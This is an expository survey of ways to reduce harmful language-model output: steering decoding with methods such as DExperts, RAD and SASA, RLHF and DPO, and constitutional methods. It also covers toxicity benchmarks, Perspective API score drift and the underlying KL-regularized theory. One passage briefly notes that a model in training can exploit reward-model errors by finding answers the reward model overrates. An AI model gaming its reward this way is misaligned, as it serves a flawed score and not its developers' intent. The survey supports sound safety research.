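# Inference-time detoxification, preference learning and constitutional methods compared as ways to reduce harmful language model outputs

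## Harmful outputs, their scoring and the three families of remedies

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, mostly from the web. These contain insults, threats and hate speech, so the model can produce them too, sometimes after an innocent opening. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, half-sentences free of toxic language and had it finish each one 25 times. For 48% of these openings, an automatic classifier rated at least one ending as toxic, meaning rude, hateful or threatening. Models that serve as assistants can also cause harm in polite language, for example by helping a user who asks how to commit a crime.

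Researchers have tried to reduce such outputs in three main ways. Inference-time detoxification steers the model while it writes, preference learning trains it on judgments about which of two answers is better, and constitutional methods have a model judge and revise answers according to written principles.

### How a model writes, and where a remedy can act

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the program almost always draws the most likely token, while at 1.0 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Most experiments also exclude the least likely tokens before drawing, because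 these tokens tend to make the text incoherent.

A single sampled token can determine whether a sentence becomes harmful. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". If the next token is "her", the sentence will probably describe violence, but if it is "his", the man may only be grabbing his coat. A list of banned words would not help here because neither word is offensive.

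A remedy can change the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one text to the next. This affects every later answer and usually requires no extra computation per answer. A remedy can also act during generation, by changing either the activations, which are the numbers inside the network while it processes a particular text, or the token probabilities the network outputs. These changes last only until the generation ends. Finally, a remedy can be applied to the finished answer, which a program may discard and sample again or pass to a model for rewriting.

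### The three families

Inference-time detoxification does not change the model's weights. Some methods shift activations, others shift token probabilities, and one recent method changes the vectors that represent the prompt inside the network. Many have a strength setting that the operator can adjust without retraining. Most need extra computation for each answer, and a strong intervention can make the text less fluent.

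Preference learning changes the model's weights. People compare two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the main model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the main model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. Most of the expense comes before anyone uses the system. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) lists the amount of human labelling and the labellers' biases among the drawbacks of RLHF.

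Constitutional methods start from a constitution, a written list of principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a model criticises and revises its own answers and then learns from the revisions. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with preference judgments from a model instead of humans. Surana and colleagues call this a variant of RLHF, which is fair for the training part, since the main difference is the source of the judgments. But critique and revision can also run each time a user asks something, in which case they change the finished answer and not the model's weights.

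### Degrees of "training-free"

Inference-time methods are often called "training-free", which means that the main model needs no update, though other components may still need training. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, compare fourteen detoxification methods in five columns. Four columns record whether a method requires retraining of the main model, gradients during generation (calculations of how the result would change with each internal number), a learned helper, or a hand-written prompt template. The fifth records whether the method has a mathematical optimality guarantee. Six of their rows show the range.

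| Method | How it works | Retraining | Gradients | Learned helper | Template | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | Further training on non-toxic text | yes | no | no | no | – |
| PPLM | Gradients from a classifier shift the activations | no | yes | no | no | – |
| DExperts | Two helper models adjust the token probabilities | no | no | yes | no | – |
| SASA | A boundary between toxic and non-toxic activations guides the token probabilities | no | no | yes | no | yes |
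| Self-Debiasing | A description of unwanted text reveals which tokens to suppress | no | no | no | yes | – |
| TIDE | Small repeated changes to the prompt's vectors lower the toxicity score | no | no | no | no | yes |

Methods marked "yes" under "learned helper" require very different amounts of work. For DExperts, Liu and colleagues trained one helper on about 160,000 toxic comments and another on about 1.4 million non-toxic ones. They also found that training on about 650 comments for three minutes on one graphics processor reduced toxicity to about the level of the best earlier method. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes SASA, which needs no second network. SASA still needs labelled toxic and non-toxic examples, and it uses a formula to find the boundary between the main model's activations for the two groups.

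Some of the methods with "no" entries still rely on a trained classifier. PPLM draws its gradients from one that detects toxicity, as Gehman and colleagues describe it, yet it is not marked as using a learned helper. TIDE, Saglam and Kalogerias' own method, requires no training by the user, but it queries a toxicity scorer at every step. In their main experiments, that scorer is a classifier Google had already trained on a large body of comments. Their optimality argument also rests on smoothness assumptions which, as they acknowledge, nobody can check by querying a closed scorer. A word filter that sets the probability of listed swearwords to zero involves no learning, but in tests by Gehman and colleagues it lowered the share of harmless prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation only from 48% to 43%.

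### Toxicity and harmful compliance

Toxicity is a matter of wording. Harmful compliance means giving real help with a dangerous request, which may not involve a single toxic word. Clear, friendly instructions for making a poison would get a toxicity score near zero, while a refusal full of swearwords would get a high one.

Detoxification papers mostly score the toxicity of short continuations, typically from base models, which are trained only to predict text. Papers on preference learning and constitutional methods mostly study assistants, and have people or other models judge whole answers, including answers to dangerous requests. A good result in one literature is therefore weak evidence about the problem studied in the other.

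Figures from Saglam and Kalogerias show the gap. They ran base models on AttaQ, a set of 1,402 questions meant to provoke harmful answers. Untreated, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B gave at least one toxic continuation for 10% of these questions, against 62% for a set of especially provocative web prompts. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the shares were 1.6% and 30%. The low AttaQ figures do not show that the models handled the questions safely, because the continuations were only 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for harmful help, and a toxicity score would not measure such help anyway.

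Researchers do not always distinguish safety from toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers and describes a recurring pattern in which researchers set out to study the safety of language models, report a toxicity score and never mention the mismatch. The score is also an incomplete measure of hateful language, because classifiers detect implicit hate less well than open abuse. Surana and colleagues give the example of a sentence that blames a group's poverty on its not valuing education, which is a hateful stereotype without any slur.

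### RealToxicityPrompts and its measures

Most detoxification papers test on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. Its sentences come from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the team took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens on average, as the prompt. After cleaning, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic on their own and 77,272 as non-toxic.

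One subset of *RealToxicityPrompts* is now used as a separate test. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which each of five untreated models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity of 0.9. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves. The nontoxic ones often contain an opening quotation mark or break off inside a stock phrase such as "full of". The dataset labels prompts of this kind "challenging", which *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) explains as prompts that consistently led the tested models to toxic text. Later users of the subset, including Saglam and Kalogerias, count 1,199. Because the prompts were selected for eliciting toxic text, results on this subset exaggerate how toxic a model is in ordinary use, but the subset does produce plenty of toxicity for a remedy to remove.

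In the usual protocol the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and a classifier scores every one. Liu and colleagues applied it to 10,000 randomly chosen non-toxic prompts, and many later papers copied their set-up. Two summary figures come out of it. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity rate, which some papers call toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5. Here is an invented case with two prompts and three continuations each:

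| | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Prompt B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.70 and 0.40, or 0.55. The toxicity rate is 0.5, since only prompt A has a continuation above the threshold. Both figures describe the worst case for each prompt. Only one of the six texts is toxic, and the average of all six scores is 0.29. Both figures also depend on the number of continuations per prompt. A fourth continuation of prompt B with a score of 0.60 would raise the expected maximum toxicity to 0.65 and the toxicity rate to 1.

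The effect is large in practice. On the 1,199 challenging prompts, Saglam and Kalogerias measured a toxicity rate of 0.639 for untreated GPT-2 Large with three continuations at temperature 0.1, and of 0.991 with 25 continuations at temperature 1.0. The model and the prompts were the same. (They changed both settings at once, so the figures do not separate the effect of temperature from that of extra tries.)

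A remedy could get a perfect toxicity score by producing gibberish, so papers also report perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the grading model gave every token of a text a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values are taken to mean better fluency, although dull or repetitive text also gets low values. The grader is usually a larger model than the one under test. Perplexities are comparable only within one experiment, because they depend on the grader, the prompts and the sampling temperature. When Saglam and Kalogerias replaced a larger Gemma model with a Qwen model as grader, the perplexity of the same Gemma 2-2B texts rose from 3.36 to 5.31. With GPT-2 XL as the grader in both cases, untreated GPT-2 Large scored 25.45 in tests by Liu and colleagues and 4.13 in those by Saglam and Kalogerias, which used different prompts and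 a much lower temperature.

### The Perspective API

Nearly all of these toxicity scores come from the Perspective API, a classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free online service. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, it built the service with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. The service gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is impolite or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation, a definition that suits comment sections better than chatbots. Hartmann and colleagues report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text. This doesn't matter for a 20-token continuation, but it is a serious limit for an assistant's long answer.

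Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on 100 human-written documents and 80% on 100 texts from GPT-2. The lower figure is the relevant one for detoxification, but Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% to support the 0.5 threshold they apply to machine-written text.

What a score of 0.7 means is itself in dispute. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a 70% probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a proportion that ordinary text does not have. On that point the objection seems right, and it makes the score safer to use for ranking texts than for estimating how common toxicity is. (Classifiers of this kind also over-flag some dialects, a bias with consequences for users.)

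The bigger difficulty in comparing papers is that the scores change over time. Jigsaw occasionally retrained the model, without version numbers and often without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, though the texts were the same. They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old, and 24 models changed places in the ranking.

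Subtracting a constant cannot correct an old score, because the drift affects some methods more than others. The expected maximum toxicity of the detoxification method UDDIA dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, but UDDIA compared less favorably with its competitors than before, since their scores had also changed. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rescore every text in a comparison at the same time. Researchers who copy baseline figures from an earlier paper may credit their own method with a gain that came from a change in the classifier.

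As of early December 2026, that advice is weeks away from being impossible to follow. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with Perspective on fixed material, but the archive has no scores for text that future models will write. Among the replacements, the open classifier Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and adopts Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. The model behind the "latest" label in OpenAI's moderation service may change without notice, much as Perspective's did. Meta's Llama Guard has open weights, but its definition of harm comes from a prompt that each user can write differently.

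## Theory: how training and decoding can aim at the same distribution

Training a model and steering its decoding can have the same mathematical goal, which is to raise the output's score on some measure while staying close to what the original model would write. Once developers have chosen the measure and the balance between these two aims, exactly one distribution over answers is best. Methods differ in how closely they approximate that distribution and in the resources they need.

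### The objective and its solution

Let x be a prompt and y a complete answer. The original model writes y after x with probability π₀(y|x), and the modified system does so with probability π(y|x). The reward r(x,y) is a number that is higher for better answers. For detoxification it could be minus the toxicity score. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π departs from π₀:

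KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as π gives more probability to answers that the original model rarely gives. The positive number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

If β were zero, the best π would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer or answers. A detoxified model might then reply to every prompt with the same non-toxic sentence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and stresses that even a flawless reward would not prevent it.

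For any positive β, the best distribution is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The function exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers y. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, papers often leave it out and write π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

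The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Put this into J, and the terms with π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so J is highest when π equals π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the full derivation, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives one in a few lines. The result is older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory.

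If one answer has a reward one point higher than another, π* multiplies the original ratio of their probabilities by exp(1/β), a factor of about 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio, so the target should preserve much of the original model's fluency and variety. An answer with zero probability under the original model still has zero probability under π*.

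Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Training searches for weights that bring the model close to π*, while decoding methods try to sample from π* without changing the weights. The simplest decoding method is a filter that discards unacceptable answers and samples again. It corresponds to a reward of minus infinity for unacceptable answers and 0 for the rest, and it samples exactly from the resulting π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the Bayesian equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for agents whose weights are inaccessible.

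### How RLHF approaches the target

In RLHF, the reward comes from human comparisons. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

An answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over many pairs, where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Only differences in reward affect the fit,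 so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set it to the average score of answers its labelers wrote.

Next, the developers train the main model with a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes answers, and the reward model scores each finished one. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected score. PPO makes the tokens of answers that score above this estimate more probable and those of answers that score below it less probable, and it limits the size of each update. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the reward as counting only at the last token, while every token carries a penalty of β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one. Over a whole answer these penalties add up to β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], and the average of this sum is the KL term in J.

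Practical values of β can be small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. At 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 485 million. Small differences in token probability can produce a factor this large because they compound. Over 100 tokens, raising the geometric mean token probability from 0.50 to 0.61 has about the same effect.

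### How DPO gets its loss

DPO starts from the equation that expresses the reward through π*. On its own the equation is of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both. It cancels, leaving

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log[π*(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)])

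Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the model in training, π, and choose its weights so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)])

Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, π equals π₀, the expression inside σ is zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the implied chance that people prefer the first answer to the second rises only from 50% to 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities must grow by a factor of about 22,000. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate into repeated words.

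With unlimited data, perfect optimization and a correct preference model, PPO and DPO would reach the same π*. But PPO scores new answers that the model generates during training, while standard DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs.

Using a constitution with AI feedback changes only the source of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues describe humans as contributing only the text that guides the model's judgments. The formulas stay the same, but a different r gives a different π*. This applies to the reinforcement learning stage of constitutional training, not the stage in which the model learns from its own revised answers.

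### What exact decoding needs

A decoding method has to choose each token before the answer exists, although the reward applies to the complete answer. Let s be the text so far and a a candidate for the next token. Adding up π* over all complete answers that begin with s followed by a gives the exact rule:

π*(a|x,s) ∝ π₀(a|x,s) · L(x,s,a)

L is the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over all the ways the original model might finish the text after a. A token should get a high weight if good endings are likely to follow it, regardless of how harmless or rude the token itself looks. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the equivalent look-ahead score β log L, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same average to weight unfinished texts.

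The average cannot be computed exactly for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token continuations. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, note that the sums grow exponentially with the length of the text. The calculation can be exact for a much simpler model. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies a model whose next token depends only on the previous one, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring tokens. One can then compute the weights backwards from the end of the text, with one matrix multiplication per position. A language model's next token depends on the whole preceding text, so this method does not work for it.

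### A worked example

Suppose a text has a first token, A or B, and then an ending, toxic or clean. The original model picks A and B with probability 0.5 each. A toxic ending follows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The reward is −1 for a toxic text and 0 for a clean one, and β is 0.5. Toxic texts therefore get weight exp(−2), about 0.135, and clean texts get weight 1.

The original model writes toxic text half the time, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Under the exact target, the toxic half shrinks to 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.068 and the clean half stays at 0.5. Dividing 0.068 by the new total of 0.568 gives a toxic share of about 12%.

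A method that reweights each token without looking ahead leaves A and B at 0.5 each, since neither is toxic in itself, and changes only the ending. After A, the toxic ending has weight 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.122 and the clean one 0.1, so 55% of endings are still toxic. After B, the toxic share drops to 1.5%. Overall, about 28% of endings are toxic. The method chooses A half the time before it has anything to penalize, and after A there is little clean text to choose from.

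Exact decoding gives A the weight 0.122 + 0.1 = 0.222 and B the weight 0.914, so it picks A 20% of the time. The endings then follow the same probabilities as before, and the toxic share is 12%. The table also includes a common approximation that looks ahead but uses the average reward of the possible endings (−0.9 after A and −0.1 after B) instead of the average of exp(r/β).

| Method | Chance of A | Toxic share | KL from original | Objective J |
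|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 50% | 0 | −0.500 |
| Each token reweighted alone | 50% | 28% | 0.23 | −0.399 |
| Look-ahead with average reward | 17% | 10% | 0.36 | −0.284 |
| Exact target | 20% | 12% | 0.33 | −0.283 |

The exact target has the best balance in the table between toxicity and distance from the original, though not the lowest toxicity. Lowering β to about 0.3 in the method without look-ahead reduces its toxic share to 12%, but raises its KL divergence to about 0.67, twice that of the exact target at the same toxicity. In real text, the extra distance may reduce fluency or variety.

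### What practical methods use instead

Practical steering methods approximate L, and RAD, GeDi, DExperts and SASA each use a different learned score to do so. Many also save time by scoring only the original model's most likely candidates, as *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) does.

Ko and colleagues prove that SASA's rule is the best trade-off at each token, with the current score as the reward, but this does not imply that complete texts follow π*. Their classifier may still provide some look-ahead in practice if it can detect that a text is heading towards toxicity.

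Another shortcut is to apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on finished answers can give fragments any score. It could score every fragment zero, for example, and so give no guidance until the last token. They instead trained a reward model on the beginnings of answers, each labelled as winning or losing according to the full answer. On summaries written by GPT-2 Large, this raised the average reward to 2.36, from 1.57 for an earlier method called ARGS. On dialogues with Llama 2-7B, the gain from −0.97 to −0.88 was smaller than the margin of error. Their decoding rule still does not reproduce a single RLHF target, because it implies a different target for each length of text.

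*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced controlled decoding, which uses the average reward from the third row of the table. A helper network learns to predict the reward that an unfinished text will earn if the original model completes it. The paper's strength setting λ corresponds to 1/β here, as does the β in SASA, so higher values of either steer the output more strongly. The rule is optimal for an objective defined token by token, which Mudgal and colleagues note is different from the objective of RLHF and DPO.

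The difference hardly matters in the worked example, but Zhou and colleagues construct a case where it does. One branch always earns a reward of 0.1, while the other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.05. As β approaches zero, controlled decoding always takes the first branch and earns 0.1, while the exact rule takes the second and steers to the ending worth 1. Zhou and colleagues also trained a helper to predict the whole distribution of rewards, from which they computed β log L. On school mathematics problems with Llama 3 8B, this method solved 78.4%, against 77.8% for controlled decoding. Its KL divergence from the original model was 2.65, against 6.39, so the gain was mostly in staying close to that model. These experiments rewarded correct answers, so whether the gain carries over to toxicity is an open question.

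*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring an unfinished text by its best possible completion. In the worked example, this would not help with the first token because A and B can both end cleanly. Both would score 0, so sampling with these scores would again give a toxic share of 28%. Scoring by the best completion works poorly when the original model is unlikely to produce that completion.

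### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling avoids the look-ahead problem by scoring only finished answers. The original model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest reward. This needs no change to the weights or the token probabilities, but generation takes n times as much compute.

Its distance from the original model has a simple limit:

KL(best-of-n‖π₀) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

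We can derive this by ranking all possible answers from worst to best on a scale u from 0 to 1, where an ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n samples then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the expression on the right. It grows slowly, from 0.64 for n = 4 to 3.86 for n = 128.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had treated it as exact. The bound is nearly exact if all answers have different rewards and none is likely to come up twice among the n samples, which is plausible for long texts. It can be far off with a yes-or-no reward. In the worked example, best-of-n returns a toxic text only if all n samples are toxic, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. For n = 3, that probability is 12.5%,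 the true divergence is 0.32 and the bound is 0.43. For n = 100, the bound is 3.6, but the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any n.

Best-of-three comes very close to the target of 12% in this example. It matches the target exactly for a β of about 0.51, because with only two reward values best-of-n always has the form of π*. With more reward values, it generally does not. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a variant that picks among the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). Its KL gap from π* shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

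Mudgal and colleagues apply best-of-n selection to blocks of several tokens, using their helper network to score the unfinished text. This matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples.

### What the theory leaves out

π* is only as good as the reward r used to define it. If r rewards low toxicity, polite instructions for a crime get a high reward, and approximating π* more closely does not fix this. Learned rewards also contain errors. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the labelers whose data they were trained on and 70% of those made by other labelers. The labelers themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A model in training can exploit errors in the reward model by finding answers that it overrates. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the model near familiar text, but it does not correct the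 reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports an earlier finding that, at the same KL distance, explicit KL penalties raised the reward-model score but not the true reward.

Optimization is also imperfect. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL distance, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. Both methods have the same optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of it. DPO failed when Zhou and colleagues trained models to find a path through a star-shaped graph, where the original model had learned to pick a branch at random. It lowered the probability of both the right and wrong paths until accuracy reached zero. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the relative probability of the two paths.

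Activation steering and self-critique do not follow the formula. Activation steering subtracts a multiple α of a steering vector from the model's activations. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) chose α by checking that the text remained fluent. Their procedure contains no β, and α is not equivalent to 1/β. The shift changes the token probabilities through the rest of the network, and nothing guarantees that answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. In self-critique, the revised answer may be one that the original model would almost never have given to the bare prompt, and no term in the procedure penalizes that difference. Researchers can still measure the reward and fluency of both methods, but they cannot derive from π* how much of one to trade for the other.

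## Benchmark tests of steering through token probabilities and prompt embeddings

Most methods that steer token probabilities share one form. At each step the program multiplies the original model's probability for a candidate token by some factor, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In place of the ideal factor L, each method uses a score that it can compute. In the formulas below, π₀(a) is the original probability of token a after the text so far, π(a) is the new probability, and α is the steering strength. (The original papers use several letters for α, including β for RAD and SASA.)

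### GeDi, DExperts and self-debiasing

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, fine-tuned a helper model that writes toxic or clean text depending on a code at the start. The program computes how probable the text, including the candidate token, would be under each code. If both kinds of text are equally common to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(clean | text) = p(text | clean) / [p(text | clean) + p(text | toxic)]

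The new token probability is π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · P(clean | text with a)^α. Krause and colleagues also corrected for text length and dropped candidates with low clean scores. The helper scores the whole vocabulary in two runs, whereas an ordinary classifier would need one run per candidate.

DExperts uses two helpers and compares their predictions directly. The expert has learned from non-toxic comments and gives token a the probability π₊(a). The anti-expert has learned from toxic comments and gives it π₋(a). The rule is

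π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · [π₊(a) / π₋(a)]^α

For example, after "he grabbed", the original model might give "her" a probability of 0.4 and "his" 0.2. The expert might give each word 0.2, while the anti-expert gives "her" 0.4 and "his" 0.1. With α = 2, the setting Liu and colleagues chose, "her" gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.1 and "his" gets 0.2 × 2² = 0.8. The program considers only tokens that the original model already finds likely, so the expert and anti-expert cannot introduce a wildly unsuitable word.

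On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts lowered the expected maximum toxicity of GPT-2 Large from 0.527 to 0.314 and its toxicity rate from 0.520 to 0.128, while perplexity rose from 25.45 to 32.41. In the same test, GeDi had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.363, a toxicity rate of 0.217 and a perplexity of 60.03. Text written by the DExperts expert alone still had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.485, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. DExperts also lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293 on GPT-3 Ada, an OpenAI model available only through an online service that showed the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

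Liu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of continuations. The workers found DExperts as fluent as untreated GPT-2, and judged DExperts less toxic 10% more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic. The toxicity rate fell by more, but it depends on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the workers saw randomly chosen ones, most of which were probably harmless under either method.

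Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used no second model. They ran the same model on the text twice, once unchanged and once after an introduction such as "The following text contains a threat". Self-debiasing treats a token as suspect if it becomes more probable after the introduction. It multiplies the original probability of each suspect token by exp(α · Δ(a)), where Δ(a) is the original probability minus the probability after the introduction, and leaves other tokens alone. For a token that rises from 10% to 15%, the multiplier is 0.61 at α = 10 and about 0.01 at α = 100.

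On the challenging prompts, self-debiasing cut GPT-2 XL's share of toxic continuations from 61.1% to 45.7% at α = 10 and to 29.5% at α = 100. Schick and colleagues also had people rate the untreated and α = 100 continuations of 100 of these prompts. The raters found 39.0% of the untreated texts and 19.7% of the treated ones toxic, while the Perspective API classified 69.0% and 31.0% as toxic. The relative reduction was similar on both measures, at 49% in the human ratings and 55% in the Perspective scores.

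### RAD

Reward-augmented decoding, or RAD, replaces the pair of helpers with one small reward model. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on two million comments with human toxicity labels, so that it outputs a reward between 0 and 1, higher for cleaner text. At each step the program takes the 20 or 50 likeliest tokens, appends each one to the text in turn, and has the reward model score the result. With ρ(a) as the reward for token a,

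π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(α · ρ(a))

At α = 100, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a token's relative probability by 2.7, and an advantage of 0.1 multiplies it by about 22,000.

Deng and Raffel trained the reward model on every beginning of every comment, using the complete comment's label as the target, so that it would give meaningful scores to unfinished text. The reward therefore predicts how the text will turn out, which provides some look-ahead. However, the prediction is based on how internet commenters finish their sentences, and the model under control may finish them differently.

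With 20 candidates and α = 100, RAD lowered the expected maximum toxicity of GPT-2 Large on the non-toxic prompts from 0.384 to 0.148. The toxicity rate fell from 0.257 to 0.005, and perplexity rose from 11.31 to 13.70. The same reward model and settings had less effect on Meta's LLaMA 65B, reducing expected maximum toxicity from 0.337 to 0.232. Raising α to 500 lowered it to 0.133, but perplexity rose from 10.42 to 28.64. The text also became less varied, with the number of distinct word pairs relative to text length falling from 0.80 to 0.70. Deng and Raffel suspect that the reward model was less accurate here because LLaMA splits text into different tokens from GPT-2.

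Deng and Raffel's comparison of RAD with older methods needs care. In 2023 they rescored the old DExperts texts and got an expected maximum toxicity of 0.201, where Liu and colleagues had reported 0.314. They were right to rescore, because the difference reflects the classifier drift that Pozzobon and colleagues warned about. For perplexity, however, they list the 2021 DExperts figure of 32.41 beside 11.31 for untreated GPT-2 Large, which had scored 25.45 in 2021. The 32.41 and 11.31 evidently come from different set-ups. RAD therefore looks far more fluent at 13.70 than DExperts at 32.41, but each method raised perplexity by a similar proportion over its own baseline, 21% for RAD and 27% for DExperts.

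### SASA

SASA takes its score from the main model's own activations. Ko and colleagues ran about two million labelled comments through the model and recorded its activations at the last token of each. They then computed the average for non-toxic comments, μ₁, the average for toxic comments, μ₂, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together within each group. If both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with the same Σ, the best boundary between them is flat and has a simple formula:

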